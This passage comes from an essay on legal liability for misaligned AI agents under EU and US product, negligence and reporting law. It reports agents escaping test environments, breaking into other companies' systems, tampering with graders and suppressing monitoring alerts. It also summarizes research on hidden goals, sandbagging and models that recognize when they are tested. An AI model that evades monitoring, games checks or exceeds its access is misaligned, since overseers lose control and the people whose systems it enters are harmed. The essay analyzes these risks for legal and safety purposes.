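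*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free speech group FIRE, discusses *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two foragers needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide and claimed that the book was a defective product. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because liability for ideas could discourage people from sharing them. It suggested that the result might be different for software that fails to do what it was designed to do. FIRE accepts that an AI system acting in the world may not raise the same concerns as one giving information. A product claim therefore has a better basis when an AI system carries out a break-in than when it gives bad advice.

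In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. A federal court in Florida let her product claims proceed because they concerned design features, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed, according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*. Lawyers disagree about whether the court found the chatbot to be a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says it did, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. Other courts may give the ruling limited weight because it came at an early stage, when a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the case later settled.

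OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. The National Law Review reports that the company called it a "software based service" in twelve lawsuits that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026. In October, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns Of 'Unknown Legal Risks' From Rogue AI Agents* reports that Anthropic has said it is uncertain whether the law will treat agents as products, services or something else. In November 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the company's argument in *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* that Claude subscriptions are neither goods nor services under a state consumer law. But that case concerned misleading advertising, so the ruling doesn't help much in deciding injury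 claims.

Several proposals would answer the question by definition. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still in committee. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would define generative AI systems as products and cover harm to businesses as well as consumers. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties such as the teacher to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

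If the law treated AI as a product, victims would still sometimes have to prove negligence. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, the AI LEAD Act's defective design claim requires negligence, but a separate claim imposes strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects.

### Models still in testing

Hugging Face could make little use of these laws, no matter how a court defined a defect. The table compares its position under the EU directive with the teacher's, assuming the developer released her agent in the EU in 2027.

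| What the directive requires | Hugging Face | The teacher |
|---|---|---|
| A release or first use after 8 December 2026 | No, the breach was in July 2026 | Yes |
| A product on the EU market or in service there | Doubtful, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased model | Yes |
| A human victim | No, Hugging Face is a company | Yes |
| Death, injury, damage to property with some private use, or loss of private data | Mostly no, since the agents copied company data and the response cost money | Yes, the agent destroyed private data |

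The last requirement would also exclude many private victims. If an agent copies someone's medical file and leaves the original intact, it has not destroyed or corrupted any data. That person might have a claim under data protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

American law raises a similar obstacle because strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. OpenAI had not distributed the research model that most of the attacking agents used. A few agents ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. For those, Hugging Face would have to argue that the defect lay in the model itself, not in the missing safeguards, and that selling the model to other people was enough for strict liability to apply.

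Product liability law may also not cover the kind of losses Hugging Face suffered. Mondaq cites *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a December 2025 ruling that product claims under New York law require physical injury. The AI LEAD Act would count financial and reputational injury as harm, a change that Bexis (2025), a product liability blogger, describes as nontraditional. But the bill assesses alternative designs at the time of "sale or distribution", so it's unclear whether it covers a model that its developer has never released.

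European law may do better when a developer uses an unreleased model in its own business. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use, and "putting into service" covers the first commercial use in the EU of a product that nobody has yet sold there. The Court of Justice's earlier decision in *Veedfald* (2001) supports a broad reading. A Danish hospital had ruined a donor kidney with a fluid made by a hospital pharmacy, and the court held that the producer could be liable even though the fluid had never gone on sale.

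A developer whose unreleased agents write its software or run its servers in Europe might be in the same position as the hospital. A pure safety test is harder to classify, because the developer is still finding out whether the model is fit to use. In *O'Byrne v Sanofi* (2006), the same court said that a product enters circulation when it leaves the production process and enters a marketing process, which suggests that a model in testing is not yet in circulation.

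This gap could grow if developers keep their most capable models in-house for longer. A bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, might narrow it for hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. On that description, liability would not depend on a sale, so the bill could cover a test like OpenAI's. Someone whom an unreleased agent harmed in another way would still have to prove negligence under existing law.

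## The defence that science could not have detected the defect

In Europe, a developer can avoid liability for a defect by proving that nobody could have discovered it. Lawyers call this the development risks defence. Even if a court accepts that the booking agent that wiped the teacher's photographs was defective because of its hidden goal, the teacher could still lose if the developer succeeds with this defence.

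### What the developer has to prove

The European Union's directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Article 11 excuses a manufacturer that proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The burden of proof is on the developer, not the teacher. The developer has to show that no suitable test existed, and evidence that it worked carefully is not enough.

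Under the 1985 directive, the defence depended only on the state of scientific knowledge when the product went into circulation. Under the new one, it also depends on knowledge gained while the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still send updates has control. Suppose the developer released the booking agent in January 2027, researchers published a method in March that would have exposed its goal, and the agent wiped the photographs in June. The developer probably could not use the defence, even though nobody could have found the goal in January.

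Software makers can no longer escape liability by showing that a defect arose after release if it came from software they still controlled. But they can still use the development risks defence.

### Two judgments on what counts as discoverable

Rulings on the 1985 directive still matter because the new wording is so similar. Britain worded the defence more loosely in its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability into negligence.

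The Commission lost *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) in the European Court of Justice, partly because it could not point to any British ruling that had misapplied the Act. The judges also explained that the standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not an industry's usual safety practices, and that courts presume the producer knew of that knowledge if it was accessible. The court's adviser, Giuseppe Tesauro, had said, for example, that a European manufacturer could not be expected to find a study that a researcher in Manchuria published in a local Chinese-language journal.

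Accessibility could matter a great deal for AI, because companies keep much of their safety research private. A rival's unpublished detection method is about as inaccessible to a developer as the Manchurian study. But the developer could hardly argue that its own unpublished methods were inaccessible to it.

The second judgment, *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (Queen's Bench Division, 2001), concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions in England and Wales. Doctors had known since the 1970s that transfusions could transmit this kind of hepatitis, but for much of the period they had no way to tell which bags carried it. The authorities argued that the defect in each infected bag therefore could not be discovered, and that they had no choice but to supply hospitals.

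The judge, Michael Burton, rejected this argument. He held that once a risk is known, a producer "continues to produce and supply at his own risk", even if it cannot identify the dangerous items. He accepted that the defence exists to avoid discouraging innovation, but thought it protected producers only against unknown risks.

Other courts have disagreed about this. In 1999, an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV because no test at the time could have found the virus in that donation. In a 1995 case about an exploding water bottle, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had refused the defence for manufacturing defects. Burton's ruling does not bind courts in the EU, and the European Court of Justice has not settled the point.

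### Three levels of knowledge about a model

Knowledge about misalignment can be general or specific, and the table shows how much each level would matter under the two judgments.

| Level of knowledge | *Commission v United Kingdom* | *A v National Blood Authority* |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models can acquire goals that nobody intended | Probably not enough to defeat the defence | Decisive: the developer probably loses the defence |
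| This model has such a goal | Decisive: the defence fails if the best accessible methods could have revealed it | Unnecessary, if the general risk was known |
| This agent would wipe these photographs | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |

The middle column is an interpretation, because the European judges did not say how specific the knowledge must be. The last row is fairly clear because the defect is the model's tendency, and the blood authorities lost their case even though no one had predicted which patient would fall ill.

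Under Burton's rule, as with foreseeability in negligence, much depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. Before HIV appeared, doctors knew that blood could carry infections, but it would be odd to say that HIV was therefore a known risk. "Models can acquire unintended goals" may be too general in the same way. But doctors knew about hepatitis C from its effects long before anyone identified the virus in 1988, so a risk can be known even if a developer does not understand how a goal forms inside a network.

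The risk that an agent will break into computers to complete a task now resembles the hepatitis risk, because developers have documented several cases. The risk that an agent will copy itself onto strangers' machines is harder to classify, because developers have listed the danger but have much less experience of it. The risk from an agent with a kind of goal that nobody has described would be more like that of HIV, and the agent's developer might keep the defence even under Burton's rule.

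A developer could also object that each new model is a new product, whereas the blood came from one continuing process. That objection is weaker if the developer used training methods that had already produced misaligned models. If the directive covered the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would struggle to use the defence on either reading, because its own records from May and June showed agents breaking out of tests.

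### How often auditors find a planted goal

If the second level is decisive, the outcome depends on how well auditors can find a hidden goal. This is hard to measure with ordinary models because nobody knows which of them have one. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or encouraging users to become emotionally attached, and then trained them not to confess.

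An AI auditor questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that examine the inside of the network did worse than that tool, although some helped with particular models.

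The results varied a lot with how the researchers had trained the models. Success averaged 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. On an easier group, the auditor found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 15 of 16 with the most effective tools.

These rates may overstate how often auditors would find real hidden goals. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Many of the 14 behaviours are also conversational habits rather than aims an agent would pursue for days. But the rates may understate what a well-funded developer could find, because the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the main results concern a single older model, Llama 3.3 70B.

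Human experts can also struggle to detect when a model is concealing its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team looking for such concealment classified one of five models correctly at first and two of five with stronger methods. One team and five models are too few to establish a general rate.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records from tests and real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

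This measures what models can do when asked. It does not show that they consider it unprompted or behave differently as a result.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 36.3 per cent of cases when it could reason first, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent.

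The simulation was realistic for ordinary coding. The best model could distinguish it from real use only 62 per cent of the time, when guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The models found it much easier to recognize the sabotage scenarios as simulated. This is a serious limitation, because developers most need realistic tests for dangerous situations that rarely occur in normal use. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident it would not be caught.

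*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that developers narrow their safety claims when a model behaves differently in tests and in use. It cites work by OpenAI in which training reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognizing the test. A developer that relied on clean test results in court would face the same doubt about those results.

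### Whether an imperfect test defeats the defence

The test in the directive is whether the defectiveness "could be discovered", not whether a typical audit would have discovered it. If the best accessible method finds goals like the booking agent's in 58 of 100 attempts, the developer will struggle to prove that the agent's goal was undiscoverable. Even a success rate of 22.2 per cent might defeat the defence, because a developer can repeat an audit. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.778^10, or about 92 per cent.

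But attempts on the same model are not independent. An average of 22 per cent could mean that auditors find one goal in five almost every time and never find the others, and then repeating the audit would achieve very little. A court should therefore give less weight to average rates than to evidence about the particular model in the case.

Experts can rerun the model after the accident and try the methods that existed before it. They would have to guard against hindsight, since it is much easier to confirm a suspected goal than to think of it in the first place. A fair test would use auditors who had not heard about the photographs.

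The developer should probably lose the defence if such auditors found the goal even occasionally, but would have a strong case on the objective test if they never found it. A court might have presumed a defect in the teacher's favour because the model was too complex for her to prove one, but the same complexity would then help the developer show that the defect was undiscoverable.

Under Burton's rule, she would still win if the general risk was known, whatever the detection rates. Research on models that recognize when they are being tested could help her, because it is published evidence that a clean test result may be wrong. The choice between the two readings is therefore likely to decide who pays when auditors find nothing.

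### Places without the defence

Member states could agree on the 1985 directive only because each remained free to drop the defence. Luxembourg and Finland had dropped it by 2001, as the Queen's Bench Division noted. Spain excludes it only for food and medicines, and France only for products taken from the human body. Germany's separate liability regime for medicines does not allow the defence, according to *Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products*. None of these partial exclusions is aimed at software, so they would not help the teacher.

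States that want to keep their exclusions have to notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new ones for specific categories of products, if these serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. To introduce one, a state must send the Commission its draft and then wait six months.

Germany's bill to implement the directive had its first reading in March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Like the directive, the bill treats software as a product. *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the German medical technology association BVMed, explains that this includes AI systems but not bare source code. In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), the industry federation BDI objected to including software but welcomed that the bill adds no stricter national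 rules. That suggests Germany does not plan to remove the defence for AI.

American law has no single equivalent of this defence. American lawyers use "state of the art" for several things, including industry custom, the safest feasible design and what scientists knew about a danger. For design defects and missing warnings, most states require the victim to show that the risk was foreseeable when the product was sold, whereas in Europe the producer must prove that the defect was undiscoverable. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), California's Supreme Court limited liability for missing warnings to risks that the best prevailing scientific knowledge could have revealed.

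The state of the art is usually no defence for manufacturing defects. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cunningham v. MacNeal* (1970) that a hospital could be strictly liable for hepatitis in blood even though nobody could detect it. State legislatures responded by protecting blood suppliers from such claims. An American developer therefore has a strong reason to argue that an AI agent's unintended goal is a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect.

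### Innovation and unchecked releases

Supporters of the defence argue that a company cannot prevent a danger that nobody can discover, or allow for it in its prices. If it had to pay anyway, it might delay useful products or leave the market. The German chambers of commerce make a broader complaint about the new law. They fear that extending liability to software and AI will harm German companies' ability to innovate and compete, and they want the law's scope to be as narrow as possible (DIHK, 2025).

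Finland built a large technology industry without the defence, but this is only weak evidence against this worry, because Finnish companies sell mostly abroad, where the defence often applies.

The difficulty of insuring against some undiscoverable defects is a better argument for the defence. Suppose such defects cost a developer's victims €20 million a year on average. If the harm comes from a steady series of separate accidents, as with infected blood, an insurer can predict the bill and the developer can add it to its prices. But copies of a model share their goals, so they could all misbehave at once. A 5 per cent chance each year that this causes €400 million in damage has the same average cost but is much harder to insure.

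The argument for abolishing the defence is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the teacher neither profited from the agent nor had any say in its release. The defence may also weaken the incentive to look for hidden goals. Partly for a similar reason, New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let asbestos manufacturers argue that the danger had been unknowable in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), a case about missing warnings. It reasoned that what science knows depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle*, the court largely limited that ruling to the circumstances of *Beshada*, but it required manufacturers to prove that the knowledge had been unavailable.

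The incentive problem is likely to be worse for AI than it was for asbestos. Doctors could study asbestos workers without the manufacturers' help, but outsiders often cannot examine the internals of a leading company's model. The objective test reduces the problem, because a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance if a university or government institute has published a suitable method. But the problem remains if the few companies with access all neglect the research.

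How courts interpret the defence therefore determines whether it rewards developers for releasing models that nobody can check. If courts ask only whether anyone could have found the particular model's goal, a developer benefits when its model is hard to audit. If they follow Burton, the developer releases such a model at its own risk, and the defence protects it only from liability for kinds of misbehaviour that were unknown. Burton's reading seems better for agents that can reach strangers' computers, because the developer can wait for better tests or restrict what the agent can reach, and the strangers can do neither.

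## Duties to monitor, correct, recall or shut down after release

A developer that could not have found a hidden goal before release may still be able to stop the agent once the goal starts to cause harm. If the developer learns that the agent has committed a break-in and lets it keep running, the next victim can complain that the developer failed to respond. The strength of that complaint depends on how much control the developer still has over the agent and what the law requires the developer to do.

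### Hosted and published models

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, every instruction to the model and every command it returns passes through them. The developer can record or filter these messages, close a customer's account, go back to an earlier version, or switch the model off for everyone within minutes. By contrast, a car maker that discovers faulty brakes has to find and contact the owners and persuade them to visit a garage, which some never do.

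A developer gives up this control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot monitor, repair or delete these copies. It can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. The developer is therefore in a worse position than the car maker, which can at least trace many owners through registration records.

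Even a developer that hosts its own model controls only part of the system. The deployer often runs the software around the model and holds the passwords, so the developer may see the agent log in somewhere without knowing whether it had permission. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer would have no more control over that copy than over weights it had published.

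### Warnings and recalls in American law

Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to warn about a product after selling it, if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire set out four conditions for this duty in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012). First, the seller must know, or have reason to know, that the product poses a substantial risk. Second, it must be able to identify the people to warn, and they must seem unaware of the risk. Third, those people must be able to act on the warning. Fourth, the risk must be great enough to justify the burden of giving it. Section 10 sets no deadline, and a seller that breaches it pays damages.

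Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. The manufacturer, Textron, had warned against riding there, but only on the dashboard. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back. One of Textron's lawyers asked for more details but apparently did not pass the request on within the company. The court predicted that New Hampshire would recognize a duty to warn after sale and let the claim go forward. A developer would be in a similar position if its monitoring staff saw an intrusion and did not tell the people who could stop the agent.

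Opponents of a post-sale duty to warn often point out that manufacturers struggle to trace customers when products change hands, according to Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016). A developer that hosts its agent mostly avoids this problem because its customers have accounts. But the people most at risk are the owners of whatever systems the agent enters next, and nobody can list them in advance. Warning customers protects these owners only if the customers then restrict the agent or stop using it.

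Strangers would benefit more from a recall, but section 11 of the Restatement makes sellers liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall or the seller has started one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. Bexis, whose blog takes the manufacturers' side, lists dozens of rulings that reject any wider duty. New York's highest court refused to create one in a 2010 case about a lift truck, and Illinois also rejects a duty to warn after sale. Bexis counts California among these states too, but the main California ruling cited concerned a medicine that a federal agency was already reviewing. California's standard jury instructions include a claim for negligent failure to recall or retrofit a product, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

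The Restatement limits the duty to recall because manufacturers would face enormous costs if every safety improvement obliged them to recall older products. It also regards government agencies as better judges of when a recall is worthwhile. Cost is a much weaker objection for a hosted model, which the developer can replace without collecting anything. Leaving the decision to agencies works only if one has the power to act, and no American agency appears to have a general power to recall AI models.

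The limit on recalls may not protect a developer that hosts its own agent, because it concerns products that have left the seller's hands. A developer that keeps running a dangerous agent is still acting, like a bus company that keeps sending out a bus with bad brakes. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product would, if anything, help a victim who made this point.

### Updates and withdrawal in European law

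The European Union's product liability directive makes a manufacturer liable for defects that arise while the software is within its control, including those caused by a bad update or by the lack of an update needed for safety. The manufacturer must pay compensation if a missing update harms someone the directive protects, but the directive does not require anyone to issue updates and sets no deadline or fine.

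A manufacturer that supplies a fix is generally not liable for its absence if the owner does not install it. This helps a developer that publishes weights and later releases a corrected version. The developer could still be liable for a goal that was in the model from the start, but it might benefit from giving up control at publication, because courts would then judge whether the defect was detectable with the scientific knowledge available on that date.

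Regulators enforce the EU's AI Act, a separate law, with fines. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk. Under Article 55, developers of these models must keep assessing and reducing the risks, and must report serious incidents and possible fixes to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

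Article 93 comes closer than anything else in these laws to a power to shut down a general-purpose model. It lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2026. It is much more useful for hosted models, because withdrawing published weights removes the official download but leaves existing copies running.

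The Act has further rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. Article 72 requires providers to monitor these systems in use. Under Article 20, they must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules. Under Article 73, they must report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner if it involves a death or disrupts critical infrastructure. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before those dates. Agents with other uses, such as rebooking flights, may never fall under these rules.

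### Incident reports in three American states

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws with shorter deadlines. Under New York's RAISE Act, the deadline runs from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Illinois uses the same trigger, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The table compares these laws with the AI Act, and in every row the developer has to act.

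| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Highest fine | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Request from the Commission | Set by the Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force |
| AI Act, Article 20 | High-risk system that breaks the rules | Immediately | €15 million or 3% of turnover | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
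| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |

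The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lists the New York fines, and a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft lists the Illinois fines. In California and New York, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face these fines, but smaller developers of equally large models must still report.

None of the three states' laws is known to let officials order a recall. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have a way to shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 has no such requirement, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes.

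SB 53 also did not cover the Hugging Face breach. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, its author, Scott Wiener, calls this a mistake. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
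- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The breach injured nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind comes closest to describing it, because some of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their records, but their usual target was an automated grader and the link to a catastrophe is weak. New York uses the same definitions, so its law probably would not have covered the breach either.

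In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach closely fits that description. The proposal also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that such monitoring is unreasonable.

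### A released agent breaks in twice

Suppose it is February 2027, and a developer's monitors show that its hosted agent has twice used a password it found online to enter another company's system while doing a customer's work. Nobody was hurt, and the two companies together spent $300,000 on repairs. The developer sells the agent in America and Europe and is large enough that all these laws apply to it.

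No statute described here clearly requires the developer to switch the agent off or tell anyone within a day. The 24-hour deadlines apply only if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Negligence law has no fixed deadline, but the developer might need only minutes to stop the agent from using passwords that customers had not supplied, or to cut off its internet access. A court would therefore probably expect the developer to do something that day, and to save its records.

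The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would probably not apply, since $300,000 is far below the $1 billion threshold. They might apply if the agent had deceived its developer to hide the intrusions. In Europe, the developer might have to report to the AI Office within about five days if the intrusions were serious enough, although the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires major harm.

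**Within a month,** California's 15-day deadline would probably not apply either. But SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If this developer's framework promises to suspend any agent that breaks into other systems, the developer could be fined up to $1 million for leaving this one running. If it rewrites the promise, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Section 10 of the Restatement would probably require the developer to warn customers well before the month ends, in states that accept that duty. In Europe, the developer would also have good reason to issue a fix, because the lack of one could itself make the agent defective.

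California and New York law both require the developer to review its framework within a year. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from January 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If the break-ins continued, the Commission could request that the agent's model be withdrawn from the European market, though it would probably need to investigate first.

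The reporting laws would add fairly little in this case, because legislators wrote them mainly for catastrophes. They also do not require the developer to tell the two companies whose systems the agent entered. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests, so a company might not learn whose agent entered its systems even if officials know about the intrusion. New York and Illinois give victims no right to sue over a missed report, and only California's Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53. A victim would have to sue for negligence, and a missed report might still serve as evidence of carelessness.

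### When a developer cannot respond, or would rather not know

Most of the product rules don't cover models that a developer uses only internally. California and New York partly fill this gap by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state a summary, normally every three months. But these summaries, too, concern catastrophes, so they might not mention an agent that keeps breaking into small companies.

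An agent may also interfere with monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress alerts, according to the Associated Press' account of California's lawsuit. This weakens any duty that begins only when a developer discovers a problem. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer whose alerts were suppressed may not be late. Negligence law and section 10 are stricter because they also cover what the developer should have known. A court could ask why the agent was able to reach the monitor, or why nobody noticed that the alerts had stopped.

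For customers who depend on an agent, a shutdown can be more dangerous than the misconduct. Suppose an agent that checks hospital prescriptions catches ten dangerous errors a day that pharmacists would miss. Switching it off for three weeks would let 210 such errors through, which is probably worse than one or two more break-ins. After a car recall, owners can often keep driving until the garage has the part, but when a hosted model is shut down, every customer can lose access at once.

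The developer can usually restrict an agent without shutting it down completely. An agent that checks prescriptions doesn't need the open internet, so the developer could remove that access and leave the checks running. Careful developers would also keep an older version ready, and careful hospitals would keep enough staff to manage without the agent for a while. If neither has done so, they can be blamed for failing to prepare, but that failure doesn't justify leaving strangers exposed for months.

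As with testing, a cynical developer might prefer not to monitor, because it has to respond to any intrusion it detects. This is especially so in California, where the largest fine for failing to report is only 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that can be fined. Some customers would also welcome less monitoring, for the better reason that the developer would read less of their confidential work.

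A developer that hosts its own model still takes a risk if it doesn't look for misuse, because much of the information is already on its servers. A developer that publishes its weights is more tempted not to look, because it would have to seek out reports of misuse. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that when New York's governor signed the act, she said a developer's report on a model that an unrelated party has modified could describe the limits of what the developer knows. That is fair to developers, but it leaves victims with less evidence. An explicit duty to monitor, such as the one in Article 72 or the one OpenAI proposed, gives developers that host their models less to gain from ignorance.

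### From an unforeseeable act to a failure to respond

Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties* explains that a manufacturer can be liable for negligence after a sale even if the product was not defective when sold. This could greatly help later victims of a misaligned agent. They would only have to show that the developer knew, or should have known, what the agent was doing and did too little about it, without proving that the agent had a hidden goal or that any test could have found it. Causation is also easier to prove when the developer hosts the model, since switching the agent off would have prevented the harm.

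The same reasoning applies to blame. A manager who reads about two intrusions and leaves the agent's powers unchanged has both the knowledge and the control that seemed to be missing when careful testing failed to reveal the goal.

Suppose an agent breaks into two companies' systems a week and the developer's monitoring takes three weeks to detect it. By then six companies have been harmed, perhaps with nobody to blame. If the agent ran unchanged for the rest of the year, it would harm another 98. A duty to respond would either prevent those 98 break-ins or give the victims a claim for failure to respond, but it would do nothing for the first six. The size of the remaining responsibility gap therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices the break-ins.

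OpenAI's agents had already escaped their test environment in May and June. Even if the first escape was unforeseeable, the July attack looks more like a failure to respond to the earlier escapes. Hugging Face could make that argument in a negligence claim even though OpenAI had never released the research model.

The argument fails if there is no time to respond, for example if thousands of copies act on the same hidden goal before anyone has read the first alert.

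## The first court cases over unauthorized acts by agents and chatbots

No court is known to have ruled on harm from an agent that escaped its developer's control. The rulings so far mostly concern chatbots that gave false information and a shopping agent that did what its users wanted. Lawsuits over escaped agents began in September 2026, and their claims are still allegations.

### False statements by chatbots

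In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not allow claims after travel, a rule stated on another page of its site, and it refused to pay.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online. Air Canada denied that it was liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one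 page more than another. Air Canada had to pay him 650.88 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada's argument would have created a liability gap, since nobody can collect money from a chatbot. But the ruling does not bind other courts. Air Canada also gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal never had to decide how much care would have been enough.

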